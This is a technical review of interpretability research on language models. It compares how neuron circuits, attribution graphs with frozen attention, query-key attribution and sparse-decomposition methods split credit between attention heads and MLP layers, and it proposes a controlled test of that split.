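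Another community, made up of seven neurons in four layers, helps the model repeat a name from earlier in the text, a behaviour that researchers usually credit to attention heads. In a prompt about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", removing the community changed the top prediction from "Delta" to "location". Removing just one of its neurons raised the average divergence on such prompts from 0.05 to 7.37. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the community may work alongside induction heads, but they haven't tested this. The neurons can't retrieve "Delta" from earlier in the prompt, so they may strengthen a name that a head has already retrieved. Even then, a circuit made up only of heads would miss a component that the copying depends on.

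As in the agreement study, attention ran normally throughout. Shilov and colleagues intervened only at the final token and only in the tested layers, so the MLPs at earlier positions and in other layers also ran normally. The 10.3% therefore measures how often a few neurons can replace the rest of a layer at one position, not a share of the model's computation. The search could have missed neurons that work together across positions, so the figure isn't an upper limit on how common such groups are.

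### Neurons with several meanings

The usual objection to neurons is polysemanticity, which *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) also raises for vision models. The agreement circuit contains examples. In Llama, a neuron's activation can be negative or positive, so each neuron needs two descriptions. One high-scoring neuron in layer 19 has negative activations on plural subjects in English. Its positive activations are less consistent, but seem to occur on plural forms of the verb "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Another neuron in the same layer has an automatically generated description about production processes, which have no obvious connection to grammar.

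Neurons' multiple meanings are a weak objection to using them to locate a computation. An ablation measures what a neuron does on the tested prompts, regardless of its label or what it does on other prompts. Multiple meanings matter much more when the goal is to explain the computation, because a description based on a neuron's strongest activations may have little to do with its role in the task.

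Neuron circuits are also hard to explain because they have so many parts. When the researchers also pruned the connections among the top 1,000 neurons for agreement, they needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness, three times as many as in the whole standard graph of GPT-2 small. They concede that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily, and that better ways to group neurons are needed.

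Neurons can be grouped into communities, but most communities found so far do simple jobs. An AI model sorted the communities from one setting of the clustering algorithm by function. It classed 42.3% as completing common phrases and only 3.7% as retrieval and computation. The evidence that a few neurons can replace a whole MLP layer is therefore strongest for grammar, formatting and fixed expressions, and weaker for the multi-step tasks that circuit researchers most want to explain. For those tasks, hidden neurons are still the safer unit for ablation because they leave no reconstruction error. Learned features may give a shorter description, provided the researcher also reports how much of the behaviour depends on the error nodes.

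## Do graphs built from MLP features understate attention instead?

Wang and colleagues' IOI diagram shows attention heads as nodes and treats MLPs as part of the arrows between them. In the attribution graphs that Anthropic researchers introduced in March 2025, the nodes are learned MLP features and the attention heads are part of the arrows. These graphs might therefore make a behaviour look like the work of MLPs, if leaving MLPs out of the nodes can make it look like the work of attention.

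### Features as nodes, heads inside the edges

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build these graphs from a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces all of a model's MLP layers together. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If $a^{\ell'}$ stands for the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$, the reconstructed MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

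$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

One feature can therefore represent a signal that several MLP layers amplify in turn. In an example about capital cities, this shortened the average path between input and output from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The drawback is that the transcoder's causal structure can differ from the model's.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the substitute by replacing every MLP output in an 18-layer model with its reconstruction. With their largest transcoder (10 million features), the most likely next token matched the original model's in 50% of cases. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still gives about 50% as the figure for full replacement. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This excludes the easiest tokens and the model's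 mistakes, so the rate on ordinary text could be higher or lower. The attention layers ran normally, so the 50% measures how well the features replace the MLPs, not how much of the attention computation a graph explains.

For a graph of a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues also add back the transcoder's errors as separate nodes and freeze the attention weights and normalisation at their values on that prompt. The result matches the original model's output exactly, but only because the error nodes supply whatever was missing. The graph's nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the errors and the output logits. As with single-layer transcoders, an edge's weight is the source's activation times a constant. That constant is the sum over every linear route between the two nodes, including routes through attention heads and the direct route along the residual stream.

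A signal that crosses five attention layers of 12 heads each can pass through one head or bypass them all at each layer, so the graph's single arrow can represent $13^5$, or about 371,000, different routes.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Take a text of two tokens, "Mary" and "to", and one attention head reading from "to". A feature at "Mary" identifies the name and has an activation of 2. The head can copy it to a later "say Mary" feature with a weight of 1. A second feature, at "to", indicates that a name should come next. If $q$ is its activation, let the head's attention score for "Mary" be $-2 + 4q$ and its score for "to" be 0. A softmax converts these scores into attention weights:

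$$A = \frac{e^{-2+4q}}{e^{-2+4q} + 1}$$

| Feature at "to" | Attention weight on "Mary" | Input to "say Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| Active ($q = 1$) | 0.88 | 1.76 |
| Removed, attention recalculated | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Removed, attention frozen | 0.88 | 1.76 |

Removing the feature at "to" eliminates 86% of the input to "say Mary" in the model but changes nothing in the graph, because the graph treats the attention weight as a constant. The graph attributes the full 1.76 to the name feature. It would show a reader that "Mary" came from the first token, but not what made the head attend to that token.

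Ameisen and colleagues describe the gap similarly. Their graphs show what information moved between positions, but "not why the model moved that information". In one example, the model completes the acronym for the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", yet "National" has almost no influence on the output in their graph. They suspect the word matters mainly by changing where heads attend.

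In other cases, the graph leaves out most of the explanation. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has edges from "Sally" features to the "Sally" logit, which show only that the model predicts "Sally" because the word appeared earlier. The standard account of induction heads also explains how the head finds "Sally", which is by looking for what followed the previous "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could look like a step backwards here. In a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter "B" beside 1945, without showing how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

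They found many cases in which frozen attention makes the graphs "essentially useless", and chose to publish examples where it was less of a problem. That is reasonable for demonstrating a method, but examples chosen this way will tend to give attention a small role, so the published graphs are not evidence of how often MLP features explain a behaviour better than attention does.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

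Kamath and colleagues set out to recover the missing part four months later. Their method, query-key (QK) attribution, splits attention scores into pairs of features, as Ge and colleagues did for IOI. Suppose the residual stream at the position the head reads from is a sum of features with activations $a_i$ and directions $u_i$, plus a bias $\beta$ and a reconstruction error $\epsilon$. The position it might attend to has its own activations $a'_j$, bias $\beta'$ and error $\epsilon'$. If $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices, the score is

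$$s = \Bigl(\sum_i a_i u_i + \beta + \epsilon\Bigr)^{\top} W_{QK} \Bigl(\sum_j a'_j u_j + \beta' + \epsilon'\Bigr)$$

Multiplying this out gives one term for each pair of features:

$$a_i\, a'_j\; u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, u_j$$

The terms sum exactly to the score. In the two-token example, "a name should come next" paired with "this is a name" would contribute +4, and the remaining terms −2.

The method also has to find which heads carry an edge. Kamath and colleagues couldn't do this directly with transcoder graphs because of the number of possible routes. They switched to sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. They then split the attention part of the edge into one term per head. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$, head $h$ contributes

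$$a_s\, a_t\,(u_t^{\top} W_O^h W_V^h\, u_s)\, A^h_{ts}$$

Using residual-stream features instead of transcoder features makes the attention part of the graph clearer and the MLP part less clear. Unlike a transcoder edge, an edge between two residual-stream features has to pass through the MLP's nonlinearity, so its MLP part is only a gradient-based estimate and may hold for only one prompt.

Edges can leave out what determines a model's answer, as one case shows. Haiku answers "Yes" to the yes-or-no question "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the stated one, but found no clear evidence of this. For both prompts, the features that led to the answer received strong input from fairly generic features at "banana", and the differences between those inputs did not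 explain the different answers.

The clear difference was in the heads that carried the information. The researchers describe "concordance heads", which attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and "discordance heads", which do so when they don't. Pairs of "yellow" and "banana" features raise the attention scores of concordance heads and lower those of discordance heads, while pairs with "red" do the reverse. To test this, the researchers suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side of these heads alone. The attention shifted as predicted, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also reverse the answer. The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

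The attention scores of these heads make the comparison, so the heads do more than deliver information for an MLP to compare. A graph that adds all the heads into one edge would hide the step that separates the two answers.

QK attribution also explained part of the multiple-choice example. The relevant heads attend to an option when "correct answer" features are active on its tokens, and moving these features to another option shifted the model's answer. The researchers could not fully trace how the model computes those features because of error nodes.

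The method explains attention scores but not how they compete to determine attention weights. A score of 2 gives "Mary" a weight of 0.88 if the other token scores 0, but only 0.12 if the other token scores 4. Kamath and colleagues can list the scores at every position, but they have to look by hand for the effects that stop a head from attending elsewhere. Their interventions on the "Aunt Sally" prompt required changing 3–10% of the model's heads. They suspect that later heads compensate when one head stops attending, because the interventions required changing fewer than half as many heads when the attention of the rest was frozen.

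### How many heads one edge can contain

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the first version of the GPT-2 study described earlier, tried to make attention easier to trace by changing the model. They gave every possible connection between two tokens in a head an on/off gate, which opens with a probability that depends on the query and key:

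$$P(\text{gate}_{ij} = 1) = \sigma(q_i^{\top} k_j)$$

A closed gate sets that attention weight to zero. The researchers then continued training the model to open as few gates as possible without predicting text worse than a set target. GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model kept only 0.2–0.3% of their attention connections at about the same loss. In a 64-token text, that is fewer than one connection per head for every five tokens, which leaves many heads attending to nothing. Keeping only the strongest connections in the original models made their predictions much worse.

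In the revised version of the study, Draye and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders to measure how many heads carry the edges of an attribution graph. A head's contribution is the amount by which an edge's weight falls when they remove every route through that head. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", features for "large" connect directly to the logit for "small". In ordinary GPT-2, it takes more than 40 heads to account for 80% of the attribution along these edges. That is over a quarter of the model's heads inside what looks like one step. In the sparse version, five heads are enough, and all five read from "large" and write to the final token. (A route through two heads counts toward both, so the contributions can overlap.)

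Over ten graphs, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of query and key positions to explain 90% of an edge. The reduction in heads, reported earlier, was much smaller, which suggests that ordinary heads spread each edge over many pairs of positions. Computing these contributions took a few minutes per graph instead of several hours. On a simple copying task, the sparse GPT-2 needed nine heads, compared with 61 for the original.

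Because so few heads were left, the researchers could examine why those heads attended to "large". Features for "opposite" and "large" mostly determined the keys, while features for bracketed tokens determined the queries. The researchers consider this consistent with Kamath and colleagues' results on antonyms. However, Kamath and colleagues found "opposite" features on the query side in Haiku, so the two models may use different mechanisms.

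The sparse GPT-2 also may not use the same mechanisms as the original. On IOI and greater-than, the most important heads in the two versions overlap by only 40–50%. Individual attention connections overlap by 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. The sparse model's graph is therefore weak evidence about ordinary GPT-2, though it is good evidence about the sparse model itself. This problem doesn't affect the count of more than 40 heads, which comes from the original.

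### What each kind of graph hides

| | Head circuit for IOI | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 26 attention heads | MLP features, input tokens, errors and logits |
| Inside the edges | MLPs that recompute their outputs | Heads with fixed attention weights |
| Usual test | Faithfulness, with every MLP running | Share of influence that comes from features instead of errors |

In both columns, the explanation consists of the nodes and doesn't identify what is inside the edges. The tests don't correct for this, because a feature graph with no reconstruction error would get a perfect score even if it didn't show how the model chose 1945.

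In Wang and colleagues' path patching, the effect of the MLPs between two heads still counted toward the edge. But attribution graphs freeze attention, so their edge weights exclude any effect a feature has by changing where a head attends. The graphs can therefore understate a feature's causal effect as well as leave attention out of the written explanation.

How much frozen attention hides depends on the task. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe how Goodfire traced the greater-than task in GPT-2 with cross-layer transcoders. For a war that began in 1711, the graph included a feature that is active only when the last two digits of the start year are close to 11, and that makes larger numbers more likely in the output. Since MLPs do most of the comparing in this task, frozen attention probably hides little of the comparison. It hides a great deal in IOI and multiple choice, where a head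 has to select the right token.

Adding attention nodes doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on attention outputs and added the resulting features to attribution graphs. This showed at which layer and position attention acted, but it helped "not as much as we expected". The new features were often easy to guess from the old graph, and they still didn't explain why heads attended where they did. Attention would have made up more of the graph's nodes, but the graph would have explained hardly any more about it.

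In the same work, Jermyn and colleagues also question whether heads are the right units. When they limited each learned attention feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. Some attention behaviours therefore seem to be spread over several heads, so a graph of whole heads can divide attention badly too.

### Attention nodes in current tools

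The standard open-source library, *circuit-tracer*, still leaves attention out of its nodes. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) use the four kinds of node from the original Anthropic work and warn that such circuits often miss features relevant to attention. The package page for version 0.5.0, from a 2026 fork of the project, lists the same four. Recent research follows the same convention. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) freezes attention patterns and notes that its edges omit features' effects on them. *DifFRACT* (2026) also freezes attention patterns, in an image generator, and leaves the causes of attention to future work.

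Attention nodes are now available as a separate option. In August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues reported that nobody had yet reproduced the attention extension on open models. By April 2026, the website Neuronpedia could generate graphs with both MLP and attention features for one model, Qwen3-1.7B (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). The graphs come from OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, and use low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), which *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* introduced.

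Lorsa does for an attention layer roughly what a transcoder does for an MLP. It learns many small attention units, each of which reads one direction from the residual stream and writes one direction back, and keeps only a few active at a time. Groups of units can share an attention pattern. The example settings in OpenMOSS's *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)* give one layer 65,536 units, of which 256 are active. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* explains that selecting an attention node also shows the query and key features that contributed most to its attention. A reader can therefore see both what a unit moved and why it attended where it did, though only as accurately as Lorsa reproduces the original layer.

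## How could attention and MLP shares be compared fairly?

A fair comparison would require more than splitting attention and MLPs into equally small nodes. The circuit also depends on the task, the prompts, the success metric and the ablation method, and any of these can produce a result centred on attention regardless of node size.

The choice of task has the most obvious effect on the shares, since attention heads must contribute much of the computation when the answer comes from earlier in the text, as in IOI. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues has four tasks. One is arithmetic, and in the other three the answer is a name or letter that already appears in the prompt, though one of those three, school science questions, also requires outside knowledge. A high attention share across these tasks could be accurate and still be weak evidence about language models in general.

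### What a name swap can reveal

One of the benchmark's IOI prompts first mentions Nick and John, who have been at a car dealership, and ends with "Nick offered a nail to". It should continue with "John". Mueller and colleagues supply eight altered versions. One changes the second "Nick" to "John", so that the right answer becomes "Nick". Another changes it to "Bob", so that no name repeats. Each comparison can detect only components whose activations differ between the two prompts:

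| What the model might compute | Second "Nick" becomes "John" | Second "Nick" becomes "Bob" | Replacement is an average over ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which name appears twice | Detectable | Detectable | Detectable |
| Whether any name appears twice | Hidden | Detectable | Detectable |
| That a person should come next | Hidden | Hidden | Detectable |

Suppose an MLP neuron at "to" detects that someone is about to receive something. It has the same activation in all three sentences, so patching it changes nothing and its attribution score is zero. But the model might not output a name without it.

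This would favour attention if MLPs did most of the computation that depends on the sentence frame. But a fixed frame can hide attention's contribution too. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) give an example from Python code, where a model has to track whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching between them misses the part of the circuit where attention heads copy the name to the final token. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced activations with averages over the whole pretraining dataset.

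The usual metric, logit difference, has a similar limitation because it doesn't measure how much a component helps the model choose a name over some other word. If an MLP raises the logits of "John" and "Nick" by 5 each, the logit difference stays the same, although the model becomes much more likely to produce one of the two names. In the benchmark's tests, Llama 3.1 8B ranked the right name above the wrong one on essentially every IOI prompt, but when it could produce any token, it gave the right name only 71% of the time.

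### Scores that change with the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind a faithfulness score:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- what value to put in their place
- which token positions to include
- whether to remove clean activations or restore them
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

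They compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

Miller and colleagues then retested Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, which had originally scored 87%. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. The score fell when they used values from single corrupted prompts instead of averages, and when they ablated at every token position. The settings closest to the original hypothesis, which ablate edges at the token positions the circuit specifies, gave a median score well over 100%. Averaging each prompt's percentage also gave much higher scores than dividing one average by another.

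However, every circuit they tested used attention heads and whole MLP layers, so their results show how much the other choices matter but not how much granularity does.

A toy model shows why no single ablation is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer, compiled from a program, that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge, from the input to an attention head, carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every text. The circuit therefore needs this edge if the researcher replaces its value with zeros, but not if the replacement comes from another text. Three circuit discovery algorithms had seemed to fail on this model, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly once the correct circuit was defined using the same ablation as the algorithms.

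More recent results agree. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, ACDC kept an average of 353 edges for IOI when it used corrupted values and 2,195 when it used zeros at the same threshold. The attention share may differ between these two sets of circuits. Seth and colleagues respond to this problem by reporting six checks of a circuit instead of a single score. A fair comparison of attention with MLPs would at least repeat the measurement with corrupted values and with averages over ordinary text, since these two kinds of values define different tasks.

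### What counts as a circuit's size

A head and an MLP layer can look equal or very unequal, depending on the unit. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, they compare as follows:

| Measure | One head | One MLP layer |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 1 | 1 |
| Outgoing edges | 409 | 408 |
| Weights | 196,608 | 4,718,592 |

The greater-than circuit has eight attention heads and four MLP layers, not counting the early layers that feed it. The heads make up 67% of these nodes but only 8% of their weights.

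Mueller and colleagues wanted to compare circuits at different granularities, so they defined a weighted edge count:

$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v) \in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}$$

The sum runs over the edges in the circuit. $N_u$ is the set of "neurons" in the sending node $u$, and $N_C$ is the set of neurons in the circuit. If a circuit keeps a quarter of the first MLP's neurons and all 408 of its outgoing edges, those edges count as only 102. The benchmark then divides the total by the number of edges in the full graph.

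This count is useful for testing granularity because a whole MLP layer adds the same amount to it however finely a researcher divides the layer. But an MLP layer also adds almost the same amount as one head, which has a twenty-fourth of the weights. A search that tries to keep the count low will therefore incur little penalty for including an MLP layer.

To score a method, Mueller and colleagues build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the graph to all of it, and measure the faithfulness $f$ of each. Their circuit-model distance is the average gap between $f$ and 1 over all sizes:

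$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a proportion $k$ of the edges. A perfect score is 0. Some of the results were:

| What the method scores | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Edges, by attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Edges, by averaged gradients | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
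| Neurons, by attribution patching | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Neurons, by averaged gradients | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Edges score far better, but this doesn't show that dividing MLPs into neurons is a mistake. The benchmark calls each coordinate of any vector a "neuron", so the last two rows mostly test the arbitrary output coordinates described earlier, not hidden neurons. Including a neuron also adds all its outgoing edges to the circuit, which Mueller and colleagues think probably explains the poor scores.

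The benchmark's baselines include no circuits of whole nodes. The smallest circuit size allows about 32 edges in GPT-2 small, but including a single first-layer head would use 409. The table therefore compares edges between large modules to coordinates inside those modules, so it can't separate the effect of granularity from the effect of scoring edges instead of nodes.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

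Even with all these choices fixed, a model may have no single circuit to measure. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* repeatedly searched GPT-2 small for IOI circuits, penalizing the reuse of edges from earlier results. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both ranked the right name first on every test prompt. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two circuits. The researchers call this close to chance, but random circuits of the same sizes would share about 46 edges, so some of the agreement is real. The two circuits also differ a good deal in how many edges lead into middle-layer MLPs.

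Across 20 such searches, the circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them. Starting from those 11, the researchers found a three-edge circuit that still chose the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input to the first MLP, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output.

Head 10.7 is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, which lower the score of the names they attend to. In the three-edge circuit, its queries and keys receive no information about the text, so it probably attends to all earlier tokens equally. It would then lower the score of a name that appears twice by twice as much as that of a name that appears once, and "Mary" would score higher than "John" without any head detecting the repetition. The circuit could solve IOI this way, but the intact model may not rely on the same mechanism.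 Half of the circuit's nodes are attention heads, compared with all of the nodes in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

An attention share is therefore a property of one circuit found by one method, not of the model or the task. A fair study would report the range over many circuits. To search for the extremes directly, it could also replace the penalty on reused edges with a penalty on edges that touch heads, and then with one on edges that touch MLPs. If equally faithful circuits ranged from 20% to 80% attention, quoting the figure for just one would be misleading.

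A stricter standard of faithfulness may narrow the range. These circuits only had to rank one name above another, with all edges outside the circuit set to zero. In the same study, the smallest overlap between circuits from the Edge Pruning method was 6% when training rewarded only the right choice of name, and 34% when training required the circuits to match the model's whole output distribution.

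### Methods that divide attention and MLPs alike

Some newer methods avoid choosing between heads and neurons by splitting every weight matrix in the same way. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, do this with a method called VPD. It writes each matrix as a sum of simple parts plus a small remainder:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each part reads one direction from its input and writes one direction to its output. A second network estimates how important each part is at each token position. Training then removes the unimportant parts in many combinations, some random and some chosen to change the model's output as much as possible, and penalises any change.

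Testing many combinations helps with the cancellation problem in whole-layer nodes. VPD has to allow for removing only one of two opposing parts. That would change the output, so VPD should count both parts as important.

Braun and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and found 9,972 parts in use across its 24 matrices, with about 205 needed at a typical position. In layer 1 (counting from zero), 848 parts are in use. For that layer's attention matrices, they list 15 parts in the query, 48 in the key, 226 in the value and 97 in the output, for a total of 386. If both counts use the same cutoff, attention has 46% of the layer's parts but only a third of its weights.

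Attention's share still depends on the unit counted. A part of an attention matrix takes 1,536 numbers to describe, while a part of an MLP matrix takes 3,840 because MLP matrices are larger. Counting these numbers instead of parts lowers attention's share of the layer to 25%. Most of the query and key parts also spread over several heads, which suggests that whole heads may be poor units even for attention.

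VPD is still a rough approximation. When Braun and colleagues kept only the parts with some importance, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

Gao and colleagues instead trained new models that are easier to divide. They forced most weights to be zero so that each neuron connects to only a few others. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Every matrix has the same fraction of nonzero weights. Each node is a single MLP neuron, attention head channel, or coordinate read from or written to the residual stream. On 20 small Python tasks, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss.

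They explained three circuits by hand:

| Task | Attention in the explanation | MLPs in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Close a string with the right kind of quotation mark | One head copies the type of mark | Two neurons detect the opening mark and its type |
| Close a nested list with the right number of brackets | One head averages over opening brackets, and another applies a threshold | None |
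| Remember whether a variable is a set or a string | Two heads pass the information along in two steps | None |

Attention dominates these explanations even though the MLP nodes are as small as possible. All three tasks depend on something earlier in the text, and Gao and colleagues chose circuits that looked simple, so these examples can't show the general balance between attention and MLPs. Their models also have a separate table that predicts each token from the one before it, which does work that MLPs might otherwise do.

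The bracket circuit is the most instructive of the three, because its explanation leaves out 48 MLP neurons in layer 7 and 11 attention channels in layer 3. Removing the final MLP hurt performance, but the researchers could make up for the loss by scaling up one earlier signal, so they treated the MLP as an amplifier. That decision looks reasonable, because the simplified explanation correctly predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the full model close too few brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same error. Even with small nodes, the researchers left the MLP neurons out of the written explanation, and the omission did little harm here.

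Successful predictions of this kind test an explanation's content better than counting the heads or neurons it mentions. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. Gao and colleagues released their pruned circuits, so other researchers could also count the attention channels and MLP neurons across all 20 tasks.

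*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* brings the same idea closer to the standard experiments by starting from GPT-2 small itself. It approximates each of the model's 48 attention and MLP matrices as the product of two sparse matrices:

$$W \approx AB$$

Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form one unit, and a circuit's size is the number of nonzero weights in its units, so attention and MLPs are measured the same way. After fine-tuning, the converted model predicted text as well as a weight-sparse model with the same number of nonzero weights. It was also more useful on IOI, because removing its circuit impaired performance, while removing the weight-sparse model's circuit had almost no effect. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so the balance between attention and MLPs found this way might not hold exactly for the original GPT-2.

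### A test that changes only the division

None of these methods isolates the effect of whole-layer MLP nodes. Haider and colleagues' joint pruning comes closer, but their comparison changed the search method along with the division of the model. A direct test would use one model, one search method and four graphs:

| | MLP layers whole | MLPs split into hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads whole** | The standard graph | Only the MLP division changes |
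| **Heads split into channels** | Only the attention division changes | Both are fine |

The prompts, the metric, the ablation and the target faithfulness (say 0.85) would be the same in all four. Every weight should also count equally, so that a head counts as much as 128 neurons in every graph. A head's own channels are arbitrary, so head channels need a fixed rule for choosing their directions. One option is to take the main directions of the head's combined value and output matrix.

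Counting nodes would make the answer depend on the division, so the test needs a measure of effect. Let $A$ be the attention nodes in a circuit and $M$ its MLP nodes. Let $v(S)$ be the logit difference when only the nodes in $S$ run normally and all others keep their corrupted values. Suppose the results are:

| Nodes that run normally | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Neither group | 0 |
| Attention only | 1 |
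| MLPs only | 0 |
| Both groups | 4 |

Attention adds 1 if the researcher restores it first and 4 if the researcher restores it last, so its share is either 25% or 100%. Averaging over both orders gives the Shapley value, a standard way to divide credit between cooperating parts:

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(A) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(A \cup M) - v(M)\bigr]$$

In this example, $\phi_A$ is 2.5, or 62.5% of the total. The researcher should also report the two extremes, because a wide gap between them means that attention and MLPs depend on each other and that no single percentage describes their contributions well.

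The same calculation on the full model, with all heads in one group and all MLPs in the other, provides a reference that doesn't depend on how the layers are divided. Each graph would need perhaps 20 searches from different random starts. The tasks should include IOI, whose answer is in the prompt, and greater-than, whose answer usually isn't. The corrupted prompts should include one version that keeps the sentence frame and one that changes it.

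Splitting only the MLPs would show that whole-layer nodes bias the analysis toward attention if attention's share fell by more than it varies between searches and moved closer to the full-model reference. The effect should appear on more than one task and with more than one kind of ablation. It would count against bias in causal share if attention's share stayed the same while the number of MLP nodes grew from a dozen to thousands. If attention's share rose, whole-layer nodes would have made the MLPs' role look larger than it was.

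Cancellation needs a separate check because it can hide an MLP layer without changing the layer's net effect. For any layer that the standard search drops but the neuron search keeps, the researcher would ablate the helpful and harmful neurons separately, then together. If the separate ablations had large, opposite effects and the joint ablation had almost none, this would show that treating the layer as a single node had hidden computation, even if attention's causal share did not change.
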